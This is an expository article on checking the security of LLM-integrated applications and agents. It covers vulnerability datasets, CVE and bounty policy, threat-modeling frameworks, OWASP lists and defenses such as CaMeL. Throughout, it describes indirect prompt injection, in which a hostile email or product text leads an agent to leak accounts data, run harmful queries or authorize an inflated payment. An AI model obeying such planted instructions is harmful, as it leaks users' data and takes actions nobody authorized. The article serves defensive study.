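# Checking the security of software whose behavior is generated at runtime by language models

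## What changes when a model decides what the program does

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces a reply. An *LLM-integrated application* is a program that sends text to an LLM and uses the reply. The reply may be only a paragraph for a person to read, but it can also be a database query, a piece of code or an instruction to send an email, which the application then carries out. In that case, part of what the application does is not written in its source code.

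Established methods for checking software security include listing what could go wrong, reviewing the design, analyzing the code without running it, feeding the program unexpected inputs and watching it in operation. Most of these methods were developed for programs whose instructions a reviewer could read in advance. In an LLM-integrated application, the reviewer can still read the code around the model, but what the program does also depends on a new reply that the model generates each time the program runs.

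### One request through an office assistant

Suppose a small company runs an office assistant with one tool for reading the company's inbox, one for querying its accounts database and one for sending messages. An employee asks it to reply to a supplier's email about an unpaid invoice. The assistant is an *agent*, meaning an LLM-integrated application in which the model chooses actions, receives their results and chooses again. On its first turn, the model calls the inbox tool, and the program fetches the supplier's email.

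The program starts by assembling a prompt, the text it will send to the model. The code contains a template with the developers' standing instructions, descriptions of the three tools and a space for the conversation so far. The finished prompt exists only while the program runs, and it includes the supplier's email word for word. In security reviews, a *source* is a point where untrusted data enters a program. The inbox is a source because anyone who knows the address can write to it. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is *indirect* when it arrives in content the program reads, such as this email.

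The developers' instructions and the email reach the model as one stretch of text. A language model does not separate commands from data as firmly as a well-written database program can. Models treat all instructions as legitimate by design, so they often cannot tell which ones are malicious, according to *CWE 1427*, the standard catalog entry on prompt injection, in the online copy kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center.

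The model replies next. In the source code, this step is little more than a one-line call that names a model and passes a few settings. The reply exists only at runtime. The same prompt can produce different replies on different days, and a new version of the model can change the assistant's behavior even if the assistant's own code stays the same. Here the reply is a *tool call*, a request that names a function and its arguments. The surrounding program carries out the request, because the model only produces text and has no connection to the database.

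To act on that text, the program has to parse it into a function name and arguments. The parser is ordinary code, and a reviewer can read all of it. But the reviewer cannot read the text that will arrive, and parsers go wrong on text their developers did not expect. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. Its parser for tool calls had a flaw, CVE-2025-9141, that allowed remote code execution. (A *CVE* is a public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability.) A parser like that would leave the office assistant open to attack even if it had a read-only database account and careful message rules.

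Then the program matches the name in the tool call to one of its functions. The source code contains the three functions and their permissions, but the sequence of calls is determined at runtime. This request could lead to one database query followed by one message to the supplier, but the model could equally generate calls for ten queries and a message to somebody else. In many agents, even the list of tools isn't fixed until runtime, because they connect through the *Model Context Protocol* (*MCP*), a standard way to connect models to external tools and data. Ma and colleagues give the example of mcp-markdownify-server, an MCP tool server with a flaw (CVE-2025-5273) that an attacker exploits through the model's choice of tool or the arguments it constructs.

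Finally the program executes the call. The source code contains a function that runs a query, but the model writes the query at runtime. This function is a *sink*, an operation that is dangerous if untrusted data reaches it, and so is the function that sends messages. *Taint analysis* traces whether data from a source can reach a sink. To connect the inbox to either sink, it has to pass through the model call, where there is no program logic to follow. A reviewer will also look for a *guard*, code that restricts or checks what reaches a sink, such as an allowlist of permitted recipients.

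A guard can check the wording of a model's output or the operations that output would perform. LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, used to run SQL written by a model directly on an SQLite database, and a malicious query could create arbitrary files (CVE-2024-12911). Ma and colleagues report that the developers fixed this with SQLite's authorizer, a mechanism in the database engine that refuses chosen kinds of operation however the query is worded. An automated repair tool that the researchers tried on the same flaw instead wrote a filter for dangerous keywords, which also refused harmless queries containing a name such as "attach".

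### Claims, evidence and assumptions

The question of whether the office assistant is secure is too broad to answer as it stands. In its glossary entry for *security assurance*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a definition of assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a security or privacy claim holds or will hold. An assurance case sets out those grounds. NIST defines it as an auditable artifact that supports a top-level claim with systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. For a program like the office assistant, the basic unit of assessment is the *assurance claim*, which states a security property of a named version and configuration, along with the evidence and assumptions it rests on.

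One such claim is that version 1.4 of the assistant, as installed, cannot change anything in the accounts database. The evidence is that the query tool logs in with a read-only account and that a code review found no other login. The claim assumes that the database enforces its own permissions, that an attacker cannot make the rest of the program run their code, and that no administrator later expands the account's permissions. Under these assumptions, the claim holds regardless of what SQL the model produces.

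A weaker claim is that version 1.4 rarely sends accounts data to an outsider when a hostile email arrives. Evidence for this can only come from trials in which testers put hostile emails in the inbox, run the assistant many times and count the failures. They need a *test oracle*, a rule for deciding whether a security failure has occurred. For instance, they might count a failure whenever a message to an outside address contains another customer's balance. That rule would miss a leak that the model paraphrases, such as "they owe you more than anyone else does".

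No amount of testing can turn the second claim into the first. After three hundred trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. This limit assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the inputs the assistant will receive in use, but an attacker has every reason to send something the testers did not think of. Attackers can also try many times. At a failure rate of half a percent, someone who sends a thousand hostile emails can expect about five to work.

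Reviewers usually can't insist on claims of the first kind throughout, because "never" is easiest to establish for coarse properties. The read-only account prevents changes to the database, but it doesn't stop the assistant from looking up the wrong customer and mailing the result to the supplier, because the company wants it to read balances and send messages. To rule that out, the developers would need a narrower limit, such as one that ties each query to the customer in the employee's request, and they would have to decide what to do with requests that don't fit.

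The same division applies to the components that monitor a running agent. A *policy monitor* sits outside the model and allows or refuses each action by fixed rules, such as allowing messages only to addresses in the company's contact list. If every message passes through the monitor and the rule is correctly implemented, the monitor supports a "never" claim about the recipients, but not about the contents. A *detector* is a classifier or model that estimates whether text or an action is malicious, and it supports only a claim about rates.

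Two measures describe the quality of a detector or any other tool that reports flaws. *Precision* is the share of reported findings that are real, and *recall* is the share of real flaws that the tool reports. Suppose sixty hostile emails arrive in a month and a detector flags forty emails, thirty of which are hostile. Its precision is 75 percent and its recall is 50 percent. Precision does not count the thirty hostile emails that the detector missed, which are the ones the company needs to worry about.

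### The flaws on record

Counting how often real programs fail in these ways is hard because most vulnerabilities in LLM software have little to do with language models. Ma and colleagues therefore sort flaws by whether exploiting them requires the model to take part. They call a flaw in LLM-related software an *LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability* if it does and an *LLM-ecosystem vulnerability* if it does not. For example, if the office assistant had a settings page that let a visitor read any file on the server, that would be an ecosystem flaw, because the visitor could exploit it without reaching the model.

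The researchers built their dataset, LiLCVE, by searching three public vulnerability databases for 230 open-source components from the target list of a bug bounty platform for AI software. After removing duplicates, they had 2,888 vulnerabilities. Five security researchers independently labeled each one by tracing how an attacker's input would reach the dangerous operation, and settled disagreements by discussion. They kept 116, of which 75 were LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities and 41 were LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities. They judged the other 2,772 unrelated to LLMs, even though all the components came from a list of AI software. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that the model was a necessary step in only 11 of the 1,229 vulnerabilities in an earlier dataset.

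The 41 fall into five categories according to what the surrounding program does with the model's output.

| Category | Cases | What the program does with the output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code or expressions | 20 | Runs it as code | LangChain, CVE-2023-29374 |
| Generated queries | 7 | Sends it to a database | LlamaIndex, CVE-2024-12911 |
| Agent or tool actions | 7 | Carries out a privileged action the model chose | mcp-markdownify-server, CVE-2025-5273 |
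| Rendering of output | 4 | Displays it as web content | ChuanhuChatGPT, CVE-2024-3402 |
| Parsing or dispatch of output | 3 | Splits it up and routes it to other code | vLLM, CVE-2025-9141 |

The office assistant avoids the largest category by design because it has no tool that runs code, but a small addition could change that. The LangChain flaw was in a component for doing arithmetic. Langroid, a framework for building agents, had a similar flaw in a feature for querying tables of data. The model wrote an expression, a data-analysis library evaluated it, and an attacker who could influence the expression could run commands on the machine. A developer who gave the office assistant a way to add up invoices might well have it evaluate expressions written by the model in the same way.

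Of the 41 flaws, 21 (51.2 percent) are rated critical, the highest severity. That fits the categories, because flaws that let an attacker run code or queries are among the most serious in software. The figure does not establish how severe problems in LLM-integrated applications typically are, because the sample is small, all of the components were open source, and the researchers left a case out of the in-the-loop group whenever the evidence was insufficient. They also started from a platform that pays for reports, which probably draws attention to serious flaws.

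In a second study, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 security advisories that mention LLM-related terms and that GitHub, the code-hosting service, published between January 2025 and January 2026. Each advisory carries labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalog of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. The most frequent were code injection, with 24 occurrences, and command injection and unsafe loading of stored data, with 22 each. All three are long-known weaknesses, and the researchers found no new class of coding weakness specific to LLM systems.

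They then drew a random sample of 100 advisories, after excluding packages with no real connection to LLMs, and two of them labeled it by hand using a list of ten LLM risks from the security foundation OWASP. Supply chain risk, which comes from compromised models, data, tools or dependencies, applied to 44 advisories. Excessive agency, where a model has more autonomy or permission than is safe, applied to 20, and prompt injection to 18. Thirty-seven advisories had more than one label. Seven combined prompt injection, excessive agency and improper handling of the model's output, which is how a hostile email would get the office assistant to do something harmful.

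The two studies classify different things, which is why Ma and colleagues can describe a distinct kind of vulnerability while Shifat and colleagues find nothing new. A CWE label describes the mistake that the attacker's text finally reaches, and 65.9 percent of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws in LiLCVE also fall under four familiar injection weaknesses. Ma and colleagues' categories describe how the text gets there. If the office assistant runs a harmful query, the label can be SQL injection whether the attacker typed the query into a web form or got a model to write it. A reviewer who knows how to deal with SQL injection can therefore still use most of that knowledge. The new work is noticing that an email can now lead to a query.

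The results of other studies also depend on what they count. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen et al., 2025) sorts 221 vulnerabilities in agent applications into 14 types with 15 root causes, spread over seven components. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) uses a system of language-model agents to classify about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. About 1.05 percent were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, and about 0.52 percent involved attacks on AI itself. This ratio of roughly two to one is close to the ratio of ecosystem to in-the-loop flaws in LiLCVE, but the definitions differ enough that the match may be a coincidence.

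### Why the records favor code

All these counts rest on public vulnerability records, which have always been a poor place to look for failures of model behavior. GitHub defines a vulnerability as "a problem in a project's code", and its advisories list the affected versions of a package and the earliest fixed version, so that users know what to install. A model's tendency to obey instructions in an email has no such version number. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) says that the main public systems suit static flaws in code but lack support for problems that emerge from a model's behavior or training data, and it argues for a separate global database of AI vulnerabilities.

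The CVE system's written rules are less tied to code. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability to include any exploitable weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, as well as conditions or behaviors that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". An assistant that mails one customer's balance to another would seem to have such a vulnerability. Insecure default settings normally count too, so an assistant that ships with write access to the database might receive a CVE for that alone. But the rules normally exclude the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection", unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. An email that slips past a prompt-injection detector will usually be excluded for this reason.

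Who assigns the identifiers also matters, because many of the organizations authorized to do so supply the affected products. OpenAI's policy on assigning CVEs (2025) excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and other model behavior, and the company generally reserves no identifier for problems on its own servers. Privately built software is missing for a different reason, which is that an earlier edition of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) advised against CVEs for products that were never publicly available. If the office assistant is an in-house program, its flaws would stay off the list however bad they were.

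Bug bounties further limited the supply of reports. Ma and colleagues used the target list of Huntr, a bounty platform. Under its *Participation Guidelines*, Huntr typically rejected vulnerabilities that were not at the code level, flaws in live systems, and demonstrations against copies hosted by a third party. Huntr has since moved from open-source bounties to competitions.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes a reasonable case for keeping things this way. It argues that a CVE is useful when it identifies a specific weakness that somebody can fix, and that an identifier for "this model is open to hostile prompts" would only repeat what is true of all such models. On this view, the flaw belongs to the application that exposed the model without adequate controls. NVIDIA makes one exception, for models that an attacker has deliberately poisoned in training.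 The CVE Program's working group on AI takes a similar view. It told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, and that it had drafted a playbook on when such issues should get an identifier.

This seems right for deciding what to patch, because the office assistant's developers can remove a permission tomorrow but can't retrain the model. It omits much of what is needed to judge how often such programs fail, because an application with no discrete defect may still sometimes follow instructions in an attacker's email. A clean CVE history is therefore weak evidence that an agent resists prompt injection.

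The boundary has exceptions. A data leak through prompt injection in GitLab, a software development platform, received the identifier CVE-2024-3303. The record that CIRCL republishes lists it under CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, which dates from 2024 and is classified as a kind of command injection. According to the guidance that CIRCL reproduces with the record, a different label may be needed where a prompt draws on third-party content that the program should not have trusted, as can happen with indirect prompt injection and as is the case with the office assistant. In GitHub's advisories, Shifat and colleagues found no field that records whether a model was involved, so they had to read the documentation of all 133 affected packages to find out which had anything to do with LLMs.

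Some failures of behavior now have their own reporting channels. OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty program for safety problems even if they aren't security vulnerabilities, including cases where an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent into taking a harmful action or leaking data. The behavior must be reproducible at least half the time, which sensibly keeps out flukes but also excludes some dangerous attacks. An email that hijacked an agent one time in ten would not qualify, but if each attempt were independent, ten copies would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

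## Threat modeling: listing what could go wrong

A reviewer can't tell from public vulnerability records whether a particular program is safe, so they have to start from the program itself. The usual first step is *threat modeling*, which means diagramming the system, working out who might attack it and how, and writing down what could go wrong. A team can do this before any code exists, when the design is still easy to change.

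### From a diagram to a list of tests

The reviewer begins with a *data flow diagram*. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) lists four elements common to every style of this diagram: external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. For the office assistant, the employee and the supplier are external entities, the program and the model are processes, and the inbox and the accounts database are data stores. The data flows, drawn as arrows, are the emails, prompts, replies, queries and messages that pass between them.

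The next items to list are the *trust boundaries*, which data crosses when it moves between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. The supplier's email crosses one when it enters the prompt. There should be another where the reply leaves the model, even if the company runs the model on its own server. The prompt mixes the employee's request with a stranger's text, so the reply deserves no more trust than the stranger's text.

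At each crossing, the reviewer asks what could go wrong. Many reviewers use STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft named for the initials of six threat categories. *Spoofing* means pretending to be someone else, and *tampering* means altering data or code without permission. *Repudiation* means denying an action when nobody can prove it happened. *Information disclosure* exposes data to people who shouldn't see it, *denial of service* makes a system slow or unavailable, and *elevation of privilege* gives someone powers they shouldn't have.

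The list soon grows longer than anyone can act on, so the reviewer ranks the threats. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) rate each threat from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and exploitability, then multiply the ratings. The scores, which range from 1 to 27, help a team decide what to discuss first, but they aren't measurements, because nobody has established that a "high" likelihood is three times a "low" one.

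Finally, the reviewer turns each threat that matters into a requirement and specifies a result that would count as a failure. Here are five requirements for the office assistant.

| Crossing | Threat | STRIDE category | Requirement | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to model | The email gets the assistant to confirm a false amount | None fits well | Amounts in messages match the database | A message with a different amount, in repeated runs with hostile emails |
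| Model to database | A query changes the accounts | Tampering | The query tool can only read | Any write that succeeds through the tool's login |
| Model to outgoing mail | Accounts data goes to a stranger | Information disclosure | Messages go only to listed contacts | Any message to an unlisted address |
| Model to tools | The model keeps calling tools until the budget runs out | Denial of service | At most twenty tool calls per request | A twenty-first call |
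| Program to log | Nobody can tell whether the employee or an email prompted a message | Repudiation | The log links each message to everything in the prompt | A message whose origin the log doesn't show |

A tester can check the last four rows without running the model, by giving the program tool calls written for the test. The false amount is harder to check because testing takes repeated runs and can only estimate how often the error occurs, unless the developers add code that compares each amount with the database.

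### Where STRIDE fits badly

The false amount doesn't fit well into any STRIDE category. The supplier may be who they say they are, nobody altered the email on its way, and the assistant uses only permissions that the company gave it. A reviewer could file the threat under tampering or elevation of privilege only by broadening those terms. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), which adapts the checklist to AI systems, broadens them by counting contamination of a model's training data as tampering and a jailbreak as elevation of privilege.

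Reviewers often apply STRIDE to one element or data flow at a time, which can miss attacks that span several. An email arriving in an inbox is normal, and so is a query going to a database, but if a model reads the email and issues the query, the email's sender could influence what the query does. Reviewers can still use STRIDE, but they should also trace every route from a source of untrusted text to a sink where the model's commands take effect, and ask what would happen if an attacker had written the command.

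Zambare and colleagues go further and call frameworks such as STRIDE inadequate for agents, partly because the frameworks treat the architecture as static. This criticism is fair when nobody updates the diagram, but the alternatives also start from a diagram or description of the system, which can go out of date just as easily.

### Seven layers and one more letter

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is a framework made for agents. It divides a system into seven layers, and the reviewer looks for threats within each layer and across them. Habler, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol*, describe the layers as follows:

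1. Foundation models, such as the LLM behind the office assistant.
2. Data operations, which include storing and processing the agent's data.
3. Agent frameworks, the software for building agents and connecting them.
4. Deployment and infrastructure, meaning servers, networks and containers.
5. Evaluation and observability, the systems that monitor and debug the agent.
6. Security and compliance controls.
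7. The agent ecosystem, where agents interact with one another.

The fifth layer is useful because a drawing of the assistant's data flows could easily leave out the dashboards its operators rely on. Habler and colleagues used the layers to list threats to A2A, a Google protocol that lets agents exchange tasks. One threat is a forged description of an agent, which leads other agents to send that agent sensitive work.

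A list like that shows that the method produces plausible threats, but it would take a different kind of study to show that the method finds more real flaws than another method, or than an experienced reviewer working without one.

Zambare and colleagues applied MAESTRO to an agent they had built to monitor a computer network. They listed ten threats and tested two, a flood of traffic and tampering with the agent's log history. Replaying recorded attack traffic markedly slowed the agent's dashboard updates. This confirms that a flood can slow the agent, but STRIDE already includes denial of service among its six categories, so the test gives no reason to prefer MAESTRO's seven layers. The layers also seem hard to apply consistently. One of the study's tables lists manipulation of the agent's memory under foundation models and supply chain compromise under security and compliance, while another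 lists them under agent frameworks and data operations.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) examines threats to the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published so that an AI shopping agent can pay on a user's behalf. Signed records, called "mandates", prove what the user authorized. The researchers wrote down eight security requirements and three assumptions, including that no LLM controls the screen on which users approve payments. They then listed 48 threats across five ways of deploying the protocol and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one deployment. No complete public deployment existed, so they built a testbed and developed attacks that covered all eight. In one scenario, every signature is valid, but a user who wants a camera for no more than $50 ends up authorizing a payment of up to $80.

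These demonstrations are good evidence that the high-risk threats are real, but they can't show which threats are missing from the list. Aviv and colleagues also compared their list with one produced by a separate method, STRIDE-GPT, and had eight raters check the severity scores. Agreement with another list or with other experts is useful, but both sides may have overlooked the same flaw.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds one category to STRIDE, an A for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, unsafe tool calls and interference with the model's reasoning. The hostile email clearly belongs in this category. *ASTRIDE* also automates threat modeling. Several models that can read images examine an architecture diagram, and another LLM merges their findings into one threat model.

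The evidence for the automation is thin. Bandara and colleagues trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 synthetic diagrams and reported that the training error fell, with signs of overfitting. In one example they printed, a model found only prompt injection in a diagram before training, but afterward also found context poisoning and unsafe tool calls. They set aside a sixth of the data for testing but reported no precision or recall, so they have no detection figures to support their conclusion that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification."

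### One test against known flaws

ThreMoLIA uses an LLM to write threat models of LLM-integrated applications. It retrieves material from design documents, earlier threat models and public threat catalogs, has the LLM generate threats, and checks the quality of the result. When Jedrzejewski and colleagues proposed it, they had done little testing beyond asking ChatGPT to analyze a simple application, and they noted that no agreed benchmark for threat models existed.

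A year later, members of the same team offered one in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026). They used two deliberately vulnerable programs. AzureGoat, a cloud application, has 7 known flaws, and VulnBank, a banking application with an AI customer support feature, has 63. The researchers gave a diagram and description of each program, but not the list of flaws, to ThreMoLIA, running on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's STRIDE-based Threat Modeling Tool. An expert then counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat listed by the tool described the flaw or the condition that made it exploitable.

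On AzureGoat, ThreMoLIA covered all 7 flaws and Microsoft's tool covered 4. On VulnBank, ThreMoLIA covered 46 from the diagram alone, 54 with some documentation and 52 with more. Merging the results from the two configurations with documentation raised the total to 58, compared with 35 for Microsoft's tool. The largest difference was in AI customer support, where Microsoft's tool missed all 10 flaws and the best ThreMoLIA configurations found all of them.

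The MAESTRO and ASTRIDE studies lack this kind of evidence. It is still weak support for ThreMoLIA in particular, because ThreMoLIA's developers ran the comparison themselves, used only two programs, and compared a merged result with a single run of the other tool. They renamed the programs to make them harder to recognize, but GPT-5's training data may have included the published flaws.

The score also resembles recall and ignores precision, so a tool could do well by producing hundreds of threats, all of which a reviewer would have to read. Adamov and colleagues argue correctly that a threat without a matching flaw can still be valid, but the reviewer would need just as long to read the list.

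The result also doesn't show that STRIDE itself is useless for AI features. Microsoft's tool derives threats from a fixed library, while ThreMoLIA combines STRIDE with AI-specific catalogs and an LLM trained on a lot of security text. If we leave out the 10 AI flaws, ThreMoLIA's best result on VulnBank is 48 of 53, compared with 35 of 53 for Microsoft's tool. Much of ThreMoLIA's advantage is therefore on non-AI flaws, and it could come from the LLM, the extra documents or the additional runs. Testing the same LLM with different checklists would help separate these explanations.

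### What the OWASP lists offer

A reviewer can check a finished threat model against two OWASP lists, and the office assistant needs both. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the *Top 10 for LLM Applications* covers the model as a component of an application, while the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* covers it as an actor with tools and memory.

The first three risks on OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the fourth to seventh as supply chain risks, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources) and misinformation. The last three are exposure of hidden context such as the developers' instructions, weaknesses in the vectors and embeddings that applications use to look up text, and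 improper handling of the model's output.

According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 contributors worked on the agentic list, and a review board with members from bodies such as NIST and the European Commission evaluated it. Its entries include goal hijacking, tool misuse, and abuse of identity and privilege. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* also lists "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", which is easy to leave off a diagram. If an employee approves the assistant's messages without reading them, the approval step provides little protection.

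Earlier editions of OWASP's LLM list were based on practitioners' judgment. For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) also checked that judgment against incident data. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote still counted for three quarters of the ranking.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may be right, but many of the incidents came from vulnerability databases, which favor defects in code, so prompt injection may simply be poorly recorded. The low count is consistent with either explanation.

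The OWASP ranking is a poor guide to the risks of any single program. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, yet in 34 of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities that Ma and colleagues collected, the program ran, queried, displayed or parsed the model's output unsafely. OWASP and Ma and colleagues used different samples, and the fall is only relative to the other entries. But a developer who checked only the first nine OWASP entries would miss the problem behind most of those vulnerabilities.

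Expert review and incident counts help show that the entries describe real problems, but they don't measure whether a team that uses the lists finds more flaws than a team that doesn't.

### Known threats and missing assumptions

Published threat lists can also be checked against disclosed flaws, and often one of the lists had already included the danger. OWASP's LLM list dates from 2023, and by April 2025 Jedrzejewski and colleagues had tabulated its entries alongside those of MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems. Their table includes direct and indirect prompt injection and data leakage. EchoLeak, a flaw disclosed in June 2025, let an attacker extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email, without the user clicking anything. The lists already included indirect prompt injection and data leakage, but a general list can't show how one could lead to the other in a particular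 product.

The agentic list shows less foresight here, because it came out in December 2025 and, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, was built from that year's incidents, including EchoLeak. It is also rather easy to fit incidents to categories afterward. Claw Times' *OWASP GenAI Exploit Roundup Q1 2026* reports that OWASP filed a breach of Mexican government agencies partly under excessive agency, even though attackers had used Claude to help with the break-in, which is quite different from an application giving its own model too much power.

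A reviewer can start from the right threat category and still miss a specific flaw, such as the file-creating flaw in LlamaIndex (CVE-2024-12911). An early edition of OWASP's list already had an entry for insecure output handling. A reviewer could have used it to write "the model's SQL may read or delete the wrong records", but would have missed that the SQL could also create files if they assumed that a database query can affect only the database.

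The AP2 specification treats every role that an LLM drives as potentially hostile, as Aviv and colleagues point out, but its protection mainly covers the signed mandates and receipts. Product descriptions, tool results and messages between agents can all shape a mandate before anyone signs it, and the specification left out the assumption that these inputs are sound. Researchers who attacked a shopping agent based on the first version of AP2 used prompt injection to change its product rankings and leak user data, even though the mandates were signed.

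Aviv and colleagues avoid this mistake in their requirements. In one, they require verifiers to enforce the limits in a mandate, and state that this doesn't assume the limits reflect what the user wanted. A reviewer of the office assistant could similarly write "the contact list contains only people who may see accounts data" beside the rule on recipients, and somebody would then have to check whether that's true.

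### Common failures

Even a complete threat list may not lead to a test. In the examples from Bandara and colleagues, a trained model recommends mitigations such as input sanitization and context integrity validation. A developer could mark both as done without anyone knowing what result would count as a failure. For the $80 camera, Aviv and colleagues require the approval screen to reject any maximum above the user's limit, so a tester can submit a higher maximum and check whether the screen rejects it.

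Diagrams also go out of date while the program is running. Habler and colleagues note that an A2A client can add and remove servers after launch. If someone connects the office assistant to a shared calendar through MCP, meeting invitations become a new source that the diagram doesn't show. Aviv and colleagues describe a related threat where several companies share a set of tools. Nothing ties a tool's name to one server, so requests for a price can reach a competitor.

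Rewording a prompt can have the same effect as adding a tool. The camera scenario depends partly on a release that changes only a prompt, which alters the rule for when an agent should object to a higher limit. A team that revisits its threat model only when the code changes would miss this release. Aviv and colleagues recommend treating prompts, thresholds and tool permissions as versioned parts of a release. Jedrzejewski and colleagues planned for ThreMoLIA to regenerate the threat model whenever a component is added, but the later test used fixed diagrams, so it doesn't show how well regeneration would work.

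Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, raised a broader objection in the ReversingLabs article. He argued that nobody can approve an agent's behavior in advance, because the agent generates it anew on every run. He is right about the behavior, but most of the requirements for the office assistant limit what the program will carry out, whatever the model outputs. The objection is stronger when tools are added at runtime. The program can still enforce a cap of twenty calls per request, but a single call to a tool that nobody reviewed may be enough to cause harm.

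## Architecture review: limiting what a misled model can do

In an architecture review, the reviewer asks which attacks in the finished threat model would fail even if the language model did everything the attacker wanted. For the office assistant, the reviewer supposes that whoever wrote the supplier's email chooses every tool call. The read-only account would still prevent changes to the data, and the contact list would still limit who could receive mail, but that person could send any customer's balance to any supplier on the list.

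*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends planning for the worst case, in which prompt injection into a model that calls tools can do as much damage as giving the attacker those tools directly. Ordinary code that limits what the program does is therefore the most important safeguard, ahead of anything that tries to keep hostile text away from the model.

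### Four limits and what they cost

*Least privilege* means giving each part of a program only the permissions it needs, as the read-only account does. David C relays a stricter version from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model processing someone's text should have its privileges reduced to that person's. A supplier has no access to the accounts database, so the assistant couldn't look up an invoice while the supplier's email was in its prompt. This would stop the attack, but the assistant could no longer do its job.

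*Isolation* means running part of a program where it can't reach the rest of the system, for example in a sandbox without network access. This suits a task like adding up invoices, where the code takes a few numbers and returns one, but not the assistant as a whole, which has to send email. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) call sandboxing too coarse for most agents because it disables legitimate work along with attacks. A sandbox also contains only the code that runs inside it, so a dangerous parser outside it stays exposed.

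A third option is to separate reading from acting. In the *dual LLM pattern*, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and calls tools without receiving any untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. The program stores the quarantined model's answers in variables and gives the privileged model only their names. The drawback is that the privileged model has to plan without the contents, so a plan for one invoice won't fit if the supplier's email turns out to be about two.

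Human approval is the most flexible limit, because a person can judge a case that no rule anticipated. But Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that frequent requests cause *confirmation fatigue*, in which people start approving without reading. They propose that an agent should sometimes ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user then answers one question instead of ten, but one careless "yes" covers all ten jobs.

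### How AgentDojo tests a design

Most measurements of these designs use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an office workspace, Slack chats, a bank and a travel service. It has 97 ordinary user tasks. To simulate attacks, testers hide instructions in data that the agent will read, and pair each user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting. The version that Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues adapted for *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) has 949 of these pairs.

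Prewritten functions check whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. These test oracles sometimes misjudge the result. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a travel "attack" that counted as successful only because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which matched the text the function searched for.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

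CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, builds on the dual LLM pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its parts, which would handle the office assistant's invoice request like this:

1. The privileged model receives the employee's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The plan might be to fetch the supplier's latest email, extract the invoice number, look up the amount owed and send it to the supplier's address in the contact list. No model has seen the email yet.
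2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable, with tags that record where the text came from and who may read it. CaMeL's developers call these tags *capabilities*.
3. The quarantined model extracts the invoice number, and the interpreter stores the answer as another tagged variable.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the policies for that tool. A policy is a Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their tags, then returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

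Suppose the email contains an instruction to send the accounts to someone else. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only return the wrong invoice number. This can still cause harm, because if the number belongs to another company's invoice, the plan will mail that company's balance to the supplier. A policy on the message tool can prevent this by checking whether the recipient is allowed to read the balance.

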